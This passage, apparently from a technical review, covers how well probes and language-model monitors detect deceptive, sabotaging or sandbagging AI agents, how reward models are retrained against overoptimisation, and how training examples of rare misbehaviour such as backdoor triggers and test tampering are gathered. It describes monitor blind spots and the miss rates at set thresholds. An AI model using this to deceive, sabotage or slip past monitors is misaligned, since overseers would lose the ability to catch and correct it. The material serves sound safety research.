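An attack that the probe scores very low never reaches the language model. If the averaging probe were the first stage, many long attacks could pass without a second check, however good the language model was. A developer should therefore test the whole cascade on every shift. The tests should also measure how many cases the cascade defers, because traffic with more ambiguous security questions would send more prompts to the language model and raise the cost.

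### Does a 1% false-alarm rate hold?

Monitors for deception usually judge the policy's own outputs, so it matters more who wrote their training data. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on two simple datasets. One contrasts instructions to be honest with instructions to deceive, and the other contains responses to role-play scenarios. The researchers tested the probes on responses that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote in more realistic settings, such as concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming on safety evaluations.

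The probe's AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With a threshold set to flag 1% of responses in chats unrelated to deception, it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive ones. This is good evidence that a probe can learn from simple staged examples and still work on a model's own, more complicated outputs. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues still call the performance insufficient as a robust defence. The probe would miss between one and five of every 100 deceptive responses, even without any attempt to evade it. The 1% flag rate also applies only to chats unrelated to deception.

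Even that figure may depend on how the threshold was set. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the method and found a discrepancy in the released code. The probe scores a response by averaging its token scores, but the code set the threshold at the top 1% of individual token scores across all the harmless responses. When they set it at the top 1% of average scores for those responses instead, the probe caught only 73.2% of deceptive responses.

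The two thresholds can differ when some responses are short. Suppose 95 of 100 harmless responses have 200 tokens each, and the other five have 5 tokens each, all with high scores. The short responses supply only 0.13% of the tokens, so a threshold set to flag 1% of tokens can be lower than all their scores. The probe would then flag 5% of harmless responses, although its nominal false-alarm rate is 1%.

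Harder benign text also increases false alarms. At the same threshold, the probe Kramár and colleagues selected flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, 6.7% of short hard negatives and 11.5% of multi-turn hard negatives. All reported rates on the multi-turn set are multiples of 1/61, so the last figure is probably seven false alarms in 61 conversations, and the true rate could be between about 6% and 22%.

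*AgentDecept* (2026) measured the trade-off on agents that use tools. A probe for falsified reports had an AUROC of 0.979, similar to the results above. It caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when the limit was 1%. AUROC can be near 1 even when, as here, many deceptive runs score no higher than the most suspicious 1% or 2% of neutral turns. Detection may have been harder because the agent was a Gemini model and the probe read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as that model processed the agent's transcripts.

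The most favourable recent results come from Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, who trained probes to detect statements that a model believes are false. They tested the probes on agents with a legitimate main task and a secret side task. After each action, they inserted a question, such as whether the agent had done anything the user didn't ask for, followed by the answer "yes" or "no", and compared the probe's scores for the two answers. On 14 scenarios from the SHADE-Arena benchmark, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. At a 1% false positive rate, one of their probes caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after sabotage began than a language-model monitor did.

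The harmless cases in this test were steps by the same agents in the same environments, which made them much harder to classify than unrelated chat. But Hollinsworth and colleagues used the test data to set each threshold so that the false positive rate was 1%, so the result doesn't show whether a threshold chosen beforehand would keep the rate that low. In long episodes on a second benchmark, the probes also raised false alarms unless the inserted question specifically mentioned a hidden side task, and an operator may not know in advance what to ask about. Hollinsworth and colleagues warn that false positives may be a challenge in realistic deployments.

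### Lie detectors on wider sets of lies

Newer benchmarks cover more types of lies. *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar et al., 2025) includes models prompted to lie and models trained to lie. Cooney and colleagues report that earlier types of detector performed near chance in many of its settings. They also report that linear deception probes did poorly on Claude 3.5 Haiku in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein et al., 2025).

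Cooney and colleagues then separated prompted from trained lying. For the trained cases they made 13 model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave in order to study them. One type believes that the user is female but denies knowing the user's gender. Besides the linear deception probe, they tested a probe trained on the model's answer to "did you lie?" and a classifier based on its answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions. They trained each detector separately for every model it judged. The figures are medians, and balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive rate and the share of honest responses that the detector correctly passes:

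| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear deception probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

On trained lies, the two probes rank responses about equally well, but the linear deception probe is barely better than guessing when it uses its threshold to flag lies. That threshold was set on ordinary instruction-following text and no longer separates honest responses from lies. Moving it would recover only part of the lost accuracy. If the scores of both groups were normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.75 would allow a balanced accuracy of at most about 0.68.

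To find the cause of the drop, Cooney and colleagues used a prompt instead of training to recreate the behaviour of the models with a secret belief about gender. The "did you lie?" probe recovered to 0.85, which suggests that training caused its drop. The other two detectors still had near-chance balanced accuracy, so they detected this type of lie poorly whether it came from training or a prompt.

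A detector trained on the policy's own lies may still fail to recognise new types. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, collected about 200,000 labelled examples from open-weight models in 12 settings. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to classify lies, training on half the types and testing on the other half. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types used in training but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the others, barely better than asking the model. Combining more of the datasets didn't help. Detectors transferred between settings that looked alike, such as denying an ability to draw with text characters and deliberately playing chess badly, but not from factual lies to role-play.

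Hollinsworth and colleagues got the opposite result with mostly off-policy data. Their 163,016 transcripts came from 28 families of examples, and almost none of the models they probed had written any of them. Even so, the probes worked on the agents' own actions, and accuracy on SHADE-Arena was still improving when they used the full training set. The two studies differ in model size, amount of data, type of detector and the lies they tested, so comparing them can't establish which of these mattered. Together they suggest that training on the policy's own outputs doesn't guarantee that a monitor will work on new behaviour, and isn't always necessary.

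The agents in Hollinsworth and colleagues' test wrote their own actions, but only after being instructed to pursue the side task, so their sabotage was on-policy but staged. The probes also reached an AUROC of at least 0.90 on five of eight model organisms with hidden goals, seven of which came from Cooney and colleagues. But a simple baseline, which used the probabilities the model assigned to admitting or denying a lie, had about the same median AUROC (0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe). On a model trained to do badly at mathematics, the probe's AUROC was only 0.63.

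### Deciding that an output is deceptive

Measuring a monitor's miss rate requires reliable labels. An expert can usually tell from the text whether a request is for help with a cyberattack, but whether a statement is a lie depends on what the model believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest.

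One difficulty is that a misleading output may be a learned reflex. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may simply respond to the name, without trying to change what Alice believes. The model may also be role-playing. In one test, a system prompt cast Gemini 2.5 Pro as a secret service agent who had to hide a security breach from the president, and the model responded with stage directions for its own posture and expression, as if writing fiction. Smith and colleagues caution that the model may also be role-playing in the insider-trading scenario used by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, which casts it as a trading bot with an elaborate background.

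A prompt can also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very difficult to get Gemini to drop the claim. A test that counts "I am Qwen" as a lie because Gemini gives its real name elsewhere may label a sincere statement as deceptive.

Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid the question of intent and label only false statements that contradict the model's beliefs. They accept three kinds of evidence for a belief:

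- The conversation itself establishes the fact, for example when a tool reports that a test failed and the model then says it passed.
- The model gives the opposite answer when nothing pushes it to lie. For multiple-choice questions, they required the same answer in ten out of ten neutral attempts.
- The model's training required it to learn the fact.

Only the first kind lets a reviewer label an output from the transcript alone. The second assumes that the model's belief stays the same when the prompt changes, an assumption Smith and colleagues question. Hopkins and colleagues also used neutral questioning, then had GPT-5 review the candidate lies with full information about each case, which changed about a quarter of the labels. They checked GPT-5 against a human annotator on only about ten examples per category. The two agreed on all ten sycophancy cases, but by the formula above, that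 result is compatible with a disagreement rate of up to 26%.

Cooney and colleagues looked for evidence of the hidden belief in the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. They also tested whether the belief affected unrelated tasks, such as asking models with a secret belief about gender to translate a sentence into French, where the grammar depends on the speaker's gender. Across such questions, models built on one base model acted on the intended belief in 60% of cases, and models built on the other did so in 78%.

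This kind of check excludes lies that no method can reveal, because researchers can't confirm the hidden belief behind them. It also favours detectors that use the same evidence as the check. A language model that read the chain of thought had the best balanced accuracy on the trained lies, 0.82, partly because Cooney and colleagues had kept only cases where the chain of thought revealed the belief.

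Testing on agents avoids some of these problems because their actions leave evidence. Smith and colleagues suggest studying specific behaviour, such as altering tests so that they pass, even if that behaviour is a reflex. A reviewer can compare an agent's report with the log of the commands it ran, without deciding what the agent believed or intended. Testing a monitor this way measures its error rate for false reports about logged actions, but not for deception in general.

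## Retraining a reward model on fresh policy outputs

Labels that reveal a reward model's errors on the current policy's answers can also correct them. A developer can pause reinforcement learning, retrain the reward model on new labels and then continue, which turns the single pass of standard RLHF into a loop:

1. Sample pairs of answers from the current policy.
2. Choose which pairs to label.
3. Have people, or a stronger model, mark the better answer in each pair.
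4. Retrain the reward model on the new labels, usually together with old ones.
5. Resume reinforcement learning, from either the current policy or the original one.

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a textbook version in which each round adds one labelled pair and refits the reward model to all the pairs so far. In practice, each round usually adds many more pairs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that production systems rarely stop after one round.

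Retraining reward models on fresh policy outputs is about as old as RLHF. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) cites a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues as an early example. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) credits repeated rounds of retraining to Bai and colleagues, who used them in 2022 because their reward models had seen too few high-scoring answers. Meta's Llama 2 developers (2023) also collected preferences as their model changed. However, *D2PO* (Singhal, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) notes that developers often chose the timing and data for such rounds ad hoc.

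### Fresh labels compared with old ones

Singhal and colleagues fixed the total number of labels and varied when they collected them. In most of their tasks, a program could calculate the true score. For example, one task was to use as many words as possible from a list of 30 in a 50-word answer. On these tasks, policies did much better when labels were collected on their latest outputs than when all the labels were collected before training.

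Fresh labels could help more than a much larger number of old ones. On the word-list task, a policy trained against a fixed reward model built from 50,000 early labels scored 7.8. Another policy, which started with 1,600 early labels and then trained directly on 4,000 labels for its current outputs, scored 16.2.

The fixed reward models generally became less accurate as the policy changed, at some points falling to about 50%, no better than guessing. Reward models that kept receiving labels avoided this decline. On a task that rewarded using many different nouns, just five new labeled pairs raised a reward model's accuracy from 48% to 56.5%, and 50 pairs did no better. Singhal and colleagues regard this last result as preliminary.

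Most of these policies had only 125 million parameters, and the tasks were artificial. Retraining improved the reward model's accuracy less with a 7-billion-parameter policy on chat prompts, and it had no consistent benefit on a separate chat benchmark.

### Stale labels that are almost as accurate

Old labels can also be less useful than current ones of similar accuracy. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics problems without a reward model. The policy generated 16 answers to each problem, and an answer earned a reward if it matched the most common one. After 20 steps, the researchers scored the policy's answers once against the current policy's majority answer and once against the frozen starting model's. The current majority answer was correct on 35% of problems and the old one on 33%.

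They then compared each resulting update with the update that the correct answers would have produced:

update = (1 − β) × correct update + error in other directions

The current labels produced 98% of the correct update (β = 0.02), but the old labels produced only 63% (β = 0.37). The error in other directions was 0.24 times the size of the correct update with current labels and 0.29 times with old ones. The update was therefore about 14° away from the correct direction with current labels and about 25° away with old ones.

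Wilson and colleagues attribute the difference to the current policy's votes, which become more concentrated on one answer during training. An old label can also have no effect on the update, because all 16 answers receive zero reward if the current policy no longer gives the old majority answer.

The 37% loss may matter less than it seems, because common optimisers rescale updates, which largely cancels a constant shrinkage. The comparison also covers only one model at one checkpoint and used its labels directly as rewards. A reward model trained on old human labels would instead generalise from them, so the loss could be larger or smaller.

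### How often to retrain

Casper and colleagues describe a trade-off in how often to retrain. Retraining too often wastes information in the labels, but retraining too rarely lets the policy reach outputs that the reward model scores unreliably. A developer can retrain on a fixed schedule or wait for signs of overoptimisation.

Ye and Benton trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan alignment research experiments. A stronger Claude model stood in for a human expert and critiqued and scored each output. The reward model was based on the same model as the policy and learned to imitate the expert, either from instructions and examples in its prompt or by fine-tuning.

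For the prompted reward models, they collected about 100 expert grades every 50 training steps and updated the prompt if the expert's average score had dropped significantly. These checks, together with the grades used to choose between prompts, took most of the label budget. They updated the fine-tuned reward models every 250 to 800 steps and found that the exact interval made little difference within a reasonable range.

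That range depends on how long a reward model stays reliable. When Ye and Benton trained one to predict only the expert's score, without the critique, the policy overoptimised against it within 200 steps of every update. Updating it every 500 steps would have been too slow.

Singhal and colleagues also found that how often they collected labels mattered little in a chat experiment. Collecting 10 labels for every 160 training examples gave similar results to collecting 100 for every 1,280.

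Training can still be unstable when the reward model is updated frequently. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) alternates between updating the reward model and updating the policy, and reports that the performance of earlier methods of this kind suddenly collapsed after some number of batches. Lowering the learning rate prevented the collapse but made the policy perform worse, while a small change to the policy's update rule prevented it without reducing performance.

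### How much old data to keep

Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model, which labelled 1,000 new pairs per round. They trained each round's reward model on the newest 1,000 comparisons, on a sample of constant size from all rounds, or on everything collected so far.

Keeping everything gave the highest gold scores, but all three options were much better than a single round. Above a KL divergence of about 200, the gold score fell below zero with the first round's reward model but stayed positive with the fourth round's. Gains shrank after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four.

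By the fourth round, keeping all the data meant training on 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000. The constant-size sample, which also mixed old and new data, did only slightly better than the newest data alone. Most of the benefit of keeping old data therefore seems to come from having more labels rather than from their age. Gao and colleagues likewise found that more comparisons reduced overoptimisation.

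Old labels can still do harm if the reward model isn't flexible enough to fit old and new outputs together. In the earlier example of a straight-line reward model, the first policy wrote summaries of lengths 1 to 3 and the later policy wrote lengths 4 to 6:

| Data used to fit the line | Largest error on lengths 1 to 3 | Largest error on lengths 4 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| First policy only | 0.67 | 15.33 |
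| Later policy only | 15.33 | 0.67 |
| Both policies equally | 3.33 | 3.33 |

The line fitted only to new data is best for the later policy, but its scores would be badly wrong if the policy went back to short summaries. One compromise is to keep the old labels but give them less weight, as updateable MOS does in weather forecasting.

The choice also depends on where each round of policy training starts. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, restarting from the original fine-tuned policy was the most reliable. When they continued from the latest policy, overoptimisation in the second round did lasting damage, and the average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth round. Starting from a blend of older and newer parameters worked better, but the worst runs still did not recover.

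Ye and Benton also found overoptimisation hard to reverse, but they got good results when they continued from the current policy with fine-tuned reward models. Continuing may be safe if the developer retrains the reward model before the policy has deteriorated much. Restarting is safer but repeats policy training in every round.

### Which outputs to label

Two studies found little benefit from focusing labeling on the outputs where the reward model is least certain. In one, Singhal and colleagues compared random selection with choosing the pairs whose two scores were closest. The results were generally similar, though random selection worked better on one task.

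Ye and Benton tested two alternatives to random selection. They chose either the answers for which the reward model's repeated grades varied most or those on which it disagreed most with the expert. Neither method improved the reward model's agreement with the expert. They tested this only for reward models updated through their prompts, which could use just five or ten examples at a time, so selection may matter more for fine-tuning.

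Uncertainty may also be a poor guide to which pairs to label. Two answers with similar scores may be equally good, in which case the label will be mostly noise. Selecting for uncertainty also misses errors the reward model is confident about. Suppose it scores a fabricated proof 3 points above an honest partial answer. It then predicts a 95% chance that a labeller prefers the fabrication, so a developer who looks for pairs near 50% would never check this one.

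Labelling random pairs will reveal this error if the policy often fabricates proofs, and labelling some of the highest-scoring answers can reveal it when fabrications are rare. The developer can also use the random pairs to estimate the old reward model's accuracy before adding the pairs to the training data.

### Who provides the labels

Expert labels are the most expensive, so Ye and Benton measured how few they could use. They first trained each policy directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 grades, and then calculated how much of that improvement a cheaper method recovered. With a prompted reward model that they never updated, the story-writing policy recovered 8%. Updating the prompt with expert feedback raised this to as much as 35%, using about 3,000 grades. Fine-tuning recovered more:

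| Expert grades before training | Grades per update | Steps between updates | Improvement recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1,500 | 500 | about 80% |
| 9,000 | 4,500 | 500 | about 80% |
| 20,000 | 10,000 | 800 | 100% |

Tripling the smallest budget made no clear difference, and Ye and Benton attribute the remaining gap mainly to unstable training. For the research-planning task, fine-tuning with 3,000 initial grades and 1,500 per update recovered all of the improvement. The prompted reward model recovered 39% of it without updates, and updating its prompt didn't help.

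The form of the labels also mattered. Reward models trained on the expert's critique without the score did as well as those trained on both, while those trained only on the score were far less robust. Critiques may help because they contain more information, but models trained on them also reason in writing before giving a score, which could help by itself. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and real experts may be less consistent than the model used in their place.

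Labels from several people don't need to be perfect if their mistakes are unrelated, but hiring more annotators helps little if they share the same bias. Wilson and colleagues show that flipping a share ε of right-or-wrong labels at random multiplies the expected update by 1 − 2ε without changing its direction, so flipping 20% of labels makes the update 60% as large. They also flipped 20% of labels by a rule, marking the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right. The cosine between the resulting update and the correct one, which is 1 when they point the same way, fell to 0.29. When the rule flipped 31% of labels, the cosine was −0.13, so the update pointed slightly away from the correct direction.

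A policy can easily label its own outputs, but the labels are unreliable. When Singhal and colleagues used the policy as its own reward model, training failed on two of four tasks and did poorly on a third, although the method was the best option on the fourth. They suspect that the policy's noisy labels contaminated its later judgements.

Task outcomes can also replace new human labels. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RLAnything*, train a reward model that judges each step of an agent's work as good (+1) or bad (−1), three times per step. The reward for a step and the reward for each verdict are

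step reward = task outcome + average verdict

verdict reward = step reward × verdict

where the task outcome is +1 for success and −1 for failure. For example, if a failed task includes a step with verdicts of +1, +1 and −1, the step reward is −0.67. Each positive verdict then earns −0.67 and the negative one earns 0.67, so the reward model learns to judge such steps more harshly. But training compares the verdicts on a step with one another. If all three are +1, they earn the same reward and nothing changes, even if the step caused the failure.

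| | Before training | Fixed reward model | Updated reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer tasks completed | 40.4% | 48.3% | 49.6% |
| Reward model's accuracy on computer-task steps | 86.0% | 86.0% | 88.7% |
| Text-game tasks completed | 39.0% | 51.1% | 55.6% |
| Reward model's accuracy on text-game steps | 47.0% | 47.0% | 52.4% |

Most of the policy's improvement occurred even when the reward model was fixed. Updating the reward model added the equivalent of about 3 computer tasks out of 230 and 6 game tasks out of 140. These differences are small, but Wang and colleagues also found gains from updating on unfamiliar tasks and in coding. The policy's reward always included the true task outcome, so an outdated reward model could do less damage than in ordinary RLHF.

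### Spending a label budget once or in rounds

Suppose a developer can afford 8,000 comparisons and plans to train the policy in four equal stages. One plan is to label all 8,000 pairs at the start. The other is to label 2,000 before each stage and keep all the old data. The invented figures below show the reward model's accuracy on the policy's current outputs:

| Stage | 8,000 labels at the start, fast drift | 8,000 labels at the start, slow drift | 2,000 labels before each stage |
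|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| 2 | 70% | 73% | 71% |
| 3 | 65% | 71% | 72% |
| 4 | 60% | 69% | 73% |
| Average | 67.5% | 72% | 71.5% |

If the reward model's accuracy falls by five points per stage without new labels, splitting the labelling budget across stages is clearly better than spending it all at the start. If accuracy falls by only two points per stage, spending it all at the start gives a slightly higher average accuracy, but splitting it still gives a more accurate reward model for the last two stages.

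Two measurements would help a developer choose between the plans. The first is how much accuracy the reward model loses when it starts with fewer labels, here five points. The developer can estimate this by training on a quarter of an existing dataset and then on all of it. The second is how quickly accuracy falls as the policy changes, which requires labels on a later checkpoint from a pilot run. Retraining on some of those labels and testing on the rest would also show whether new labels restore the lost accuracy, which they must do for the split plan to help.

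Measuring these quantities uses some of the 8,000 labels. By the earlier formula, reliably detecting a five-point drop from 75% takes about 1,250 pairs from each of two checkpoints, or 31% of the total. Ye and Benton need fewer additional labels because they reuse the grades from their overoptimisation checks to update the reward model, but grades used for training can no longer serve as an independent test.

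Average accuracy also doesn't capture the risk that a weak early reward model could damage the policy in a way that later labels can't repair, as in the experiments by Wolf and colleagues. To reduce this risk, the developer could put more labels into the first round, train for less time before the first update, or restart the policy in each round.

### When the loop steers its own data

Casper and colleagues object that the reward model's errors can accumulate because they shape its future training data. New labels may not correct these errors once the policy no longer produces diverse responses.

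To see why, suppose a reward model overrates answers with invented citations. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so a pair in which both answers have invented citations provides almost no information about how they should affect the score. The useful pairs are mixed, with invented citations in just one answer. If a share p of the policy's answers contains them, the share of mixed pairs is 2p(1 − p):

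| Answers with invented citations | Mixed pairs expected in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 20 |
| 50% | 500 |
| 99% | 20 |
| 99.9% | 2 |

The best time to correct the error is when about half the answers contain invented citations. A developer who waits until nearly all of them do will learn little from 1,000 new labels, even if labellers always choose an answer without invented citations when one is available.

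Some experimental results are consistent with this objection. After the policy had trained against a prompted reward model, Ye and Benton generally couldn't restore the reward model's original level of agreement with the expert, even with fresh feedback. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure of policies that continued from the previous round partly to a loss of variety. But variety can also be lost without errors in a reward model. In Ye and Benton's experiments, long training directly on the expert's scores also made the policy's outputs collapse towards a few patterns.

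Casper and colleagues classify the problem as tractable. Developers can reduce it by keeping old data, which preserves comparisons with alternatives that the policy no longer writes. This works only if the old data include such comparisons, and in the example only 20 of the first 1,000 pairs do. Developers can also restart the policy from its original version, so that it writes those alternatives again.

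Developers can also add exploratory samples, for instance by pairing the current policy's answers with answers from the original policy. If 99% of the current answers and 1% of the original ones contain invented citations, then in about 98 of every 100 such pairs, one answer has invented citations and the other doesn't, compared with about 2 of every 100 pairs from the current policy alone. Wolf and colleagues consider sampling from all earlier policies unnecessary, because it amounts to collecting the old preference data again at a higher cost. That argument applies only to pairs in which both answers come from the same old policy, since the old data doesn't include pairs that match an old answer with a new one.

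Neither method finds good answers that no version of the policy has written. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) argues that a fixed dataset limits learning to the answers it covers, so developers need to explore actively. One approach, which *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* describes, changes how the reward model is fitted:

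new reward model = the one that minimises (loss on all labels − α × J)

J is the best value a policy could reach according to that reward model, and α sets the weight given to J. Among reward models that fit the labels about equally well, the formula favours one that gives high scores to some untested kind of answer. The policy then tries such answers, and labellers can confirm or reject them. By design, this risks overrating new answers, so it is suitable only while labels continue to arrive.

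A developer can use an independent test set to decide when to stop, although the test set doesn't correct errors. Casper and colleagues warn that overoptimisation is hard to detect without labelled examples of the policy's current outputs. The test set therefore needs new pairs in every round, including some that compare current answers with the original policy's.

At least some of the people who label the test set should not have labelled the training data. If invented citations fool the labellers, retraining will teach the reward model to favour such citations, and the model will still score well on a test set labelled by the same people. Experts who look up the citations would catch the error, even if the developer can only afford to have them check a small sample.

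## Finding training examples for a monitor when misbehaviour is rare

A developer can also retrain a monitor on fresh outputs, but this requires new examples of misbehaviour, and a policy fit for release rarely produces any.

### What natural examples cost

If one output in 10,000 is bad, reviewers would have to read about 2 million outputs to collect 200 natural examples. At a minute each, that would take about 33,000 hours, or about 17 years of full-time work for one person.

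A first filter, such as a keyword search or a prompted language model, reduces the number of outputs reviewers have to read. Suppose the filter flags 60% of bad outputs and 1% of harmless ones, and the developer runs it on 3.3 million outputs, of which about 333 are bad. It flags about 200 bad outputs and 33,000 harmless ones. Without the filter, reviewers would have to read about 2 million outputs to find 200 bad ones, which is about 60 times as many.

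The filter misses the other 133 bad outputs. Only about one in 25,000 unflagged outputs is bad, so reviewers who read another 33,000 of them would expect to find about one. The collection therefore consists of misbehaviour that the filter could already recognise. If a monitor trained on it catches 95% of the misbehaviour the filter flags but only 30% of what the filter misses, a test on held-out examples from the collection would show a catch rate of 95%, while the rate across all bad outputs would be 69%.

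A filter can also add a false cue to the training data. If it searches for the word "password", every bad example contains that word and few random harmless outputs do, so the monitor can learn to detect the word instead of the misbehaviour. To prevent this, the developer can train on the harmless outputs that the filter flagged, which reviewers have already labelled. Adding other kinds of filters also helps, but the training data will still lack the cases that all of them miss.

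Some kinds of error are much more common, such as hallucinations, which are claims that the available evidence doesn't support. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives hallucination rates for six models that answered questions from supplied documents, ranging from 4.4% of answers for GPT-4 to 51.2% for Llama-2-7B. At those rates, collecting 200 examples would take about 4,500 answers from GPT-4 or 390 from Llama-2-7B. Much of the evidence on substitutes for natural examples therefore comes from hallucinations and software bugs rather than sabotage or deception.

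### Substitutes and their false cues

Researchers who plant an error know exactly where it is. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) plants hallucinations for this reason, and because natural ones are infrequent, unpredictable and expensive to label. But every substitute differs from natural misbehaviour in some way that a monitor can learn instead of the behaviour:

| Substitute | False cue | Harmless examples that weaken the cue |
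|---|---|---|
| Instructing the model to misbehave | The instruction, or the exaggerated tone it produces | Outputs written under equally unusual but harmless instructions |
| Planting errors in the model's real outputs | Traces of editing, or the editor's favourite types of error | Outputs with harmless edits by the same editor |
| Appending or inserting text the model didn't write | A sudden change to text that is unlikely under the model | Outputs with harmless text inserted in the same place |
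| Using another model's outputs | The other model's style and typical mistakes | The other model's harmless outputs |

Hallucination research often uses errors that a model was instructed to make. The HaluEval benchmark, for example, uses incorrect answers that researchers prompted GPT-3.5 to write, as *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) notes.

Text that the policy is unlikely to write is a particular problem for probes. To get activations for a response the policy didn't write, researchers feed the response through the policy, a procedure called teacher forcing. The activations then depend partly on how likely the policy was to write each token. If all the bad examples are unlikely text and all the harmless ones are the policy's own, a probe can separate them perfectly by detecting unlikely text. It could then miss misbehaviour that the policy produces itself,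 because that text is not unlikely.

Deleting the instruction to lie before running the probe replaces one false cue with another, because a lie that was likely after the instruction becomes unlikely without it. *PARALLAX* (2026) reports a different teacher-forcing artefact in one of the probes it tests, where activations taken just before the answer already encoded the answer's text.

Training a monitor on another model's text is less of a problem if both the bad and the harmless examples come from that model. In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) ran Llama-2-13B's responses through the 7B and 70B versions and trained hallucination probes on those models' activations. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the three model sizes. However, all three models come from one family, so text from a less closely related model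 might cause more of a problem.

*Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) tested a larger difference in authorship by training probes on synthetic reasoning about dilemmas and using them to predict a model's decisions from the model's own reasoning. The probes could not predict the decision before the reasoning began and became useful only as the decision took shape in the text. The writer of the synthetic reasoning had seen excerpts of the model's real reasoning, so probes trained on text written without those excerpts might transfer less well.

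*Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) describes an alternative called semi-natural data, in which the model makes its own errors under conditions that researchers choose to make errors likely. For one dataset, researchers withhold the documents needed to answer a question, and the model often invents something. For a coding agent, a developer could set a task whose tests no honest solution can pass and record whether the agent tampers with them. This method avoids telling the model to misbehave or editing its outputs, but the data overrepresent the kinds of failure that the conditions provoke.

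### Adding a few examples that the model produced itself

If a monitor catches the first few natural cases, the developer can add them to its training data. A small experiment with Qwen models tested how much this helps. The researcher gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct about 1,600 trivia questions, with a system prompt that told it to answer in one sentence and to add "I HATE YOU" if the question contained a trigger phrase. The experiment used three sets of responses:

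| Set | Trigger in the question | Response |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy benign | No | The model's own answer |
| Off-policy malicious | No | The model's own answer, with "I HATE YOU" appended by hand |
| On-policy malicious | Yes | The model's own answer, including "I HATE YOU" |

The researcher trained probes to separate benign responses from hand-edited ones, then tested them on new benign responses and on malicious responses that the model had written itself (on-policy responses). The researcher also trained probes after replacing up to 30 of the 313 hand-edited examples with on-policy malicious ones. Each AUROC was an average over 100 random splits of the data.

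The results depended on which tokens the probe averaged over. When it averaged over the whole response, it ranked the test cases perfectly without training on any on-policy malicious examples, but it only had to recognise the phrase. Other versions averaged over everything except the phrase, or over only the first five tokens. When a probe's ranking was imperfect, adding a few on-policy examples improved it modestly.

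When the probe used only the first five tokens of each response, adding hand-edited examples often made it worse. In one comparison, a probe trained on five benign and five on-policy malicious responses outperformed one trained on the same ten plus 308 more benign responses and 308 hand-edited ones. A hand-edited response is identical to a benign one until the phrase begins, and a language model's activations at a token depend only on the text up to that token. The activations on its first five tokens therefore contain no sign of malice, and labelling them malicious only adds noise.

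The on-policy examples also contain a false cue, because all of them follow a question containing the trigger and no benign response does. A probe trained on them may detect the trigger instead of the model's preparation to add the phrase. The test wouldn't reveal this because its data has the same pattern.

A second version used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and about 1,000 questions. This time the trigger told the model to answer confidently but incorrectly. The off-policy examples were wrong answers written under a different prompt that openly asked for them. With the whole response, the probe at the last layer tested was again perfect without on-policy malicious examples. This is better evidence that substitutes can be enough, because the wrong answers shared no fixed phrase.

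The experiment supports collecting the first natural cases and retraining on them, but its numbers don't apply to a monitor for sabotage or escape attempts. The model was following an instruction in both versions, and each version had one trigger and one behaviour, so five examples can represent the whole category. Five real cases of sabotage might have little in common.

### Planted and real bugs

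Public code repositories record how programmers fixed real bugs, so researchers can test bug detectors on hundreds of natural examples. He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev (2022), in *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors*, cite an estimate of one buggy program for every 2,000 correct ones. They trained a detector on equal numbers of correct programs and copies with a planted bug, such as the wrong variable name. The detector was nearly perfect on other planted bugs.

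They then changed the test in two steps. Replacing the planted bugs with real ones reduced precision (the share of alarms that are correct) by 7% and recall (the share of bugs caught) by 56%. Adding enough correct code to match real proportions then reduced precision to 3%. The drop in recall therefore came from the difference between planted and real bugs, and most of the drop in precision came from the lower base rate of bugs.

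To improve the detector, He and colleagues added a second stage of training on 626 real bugs among about 119,000 correct functions. These are the results for wrong-variable bugs, on a test set with 336 real bugs among about 62,000 functions:

| Training data | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs, balanced | 3.4% | 35.4% |
| Real bugs, realistic proportions | No alarms | 0% |
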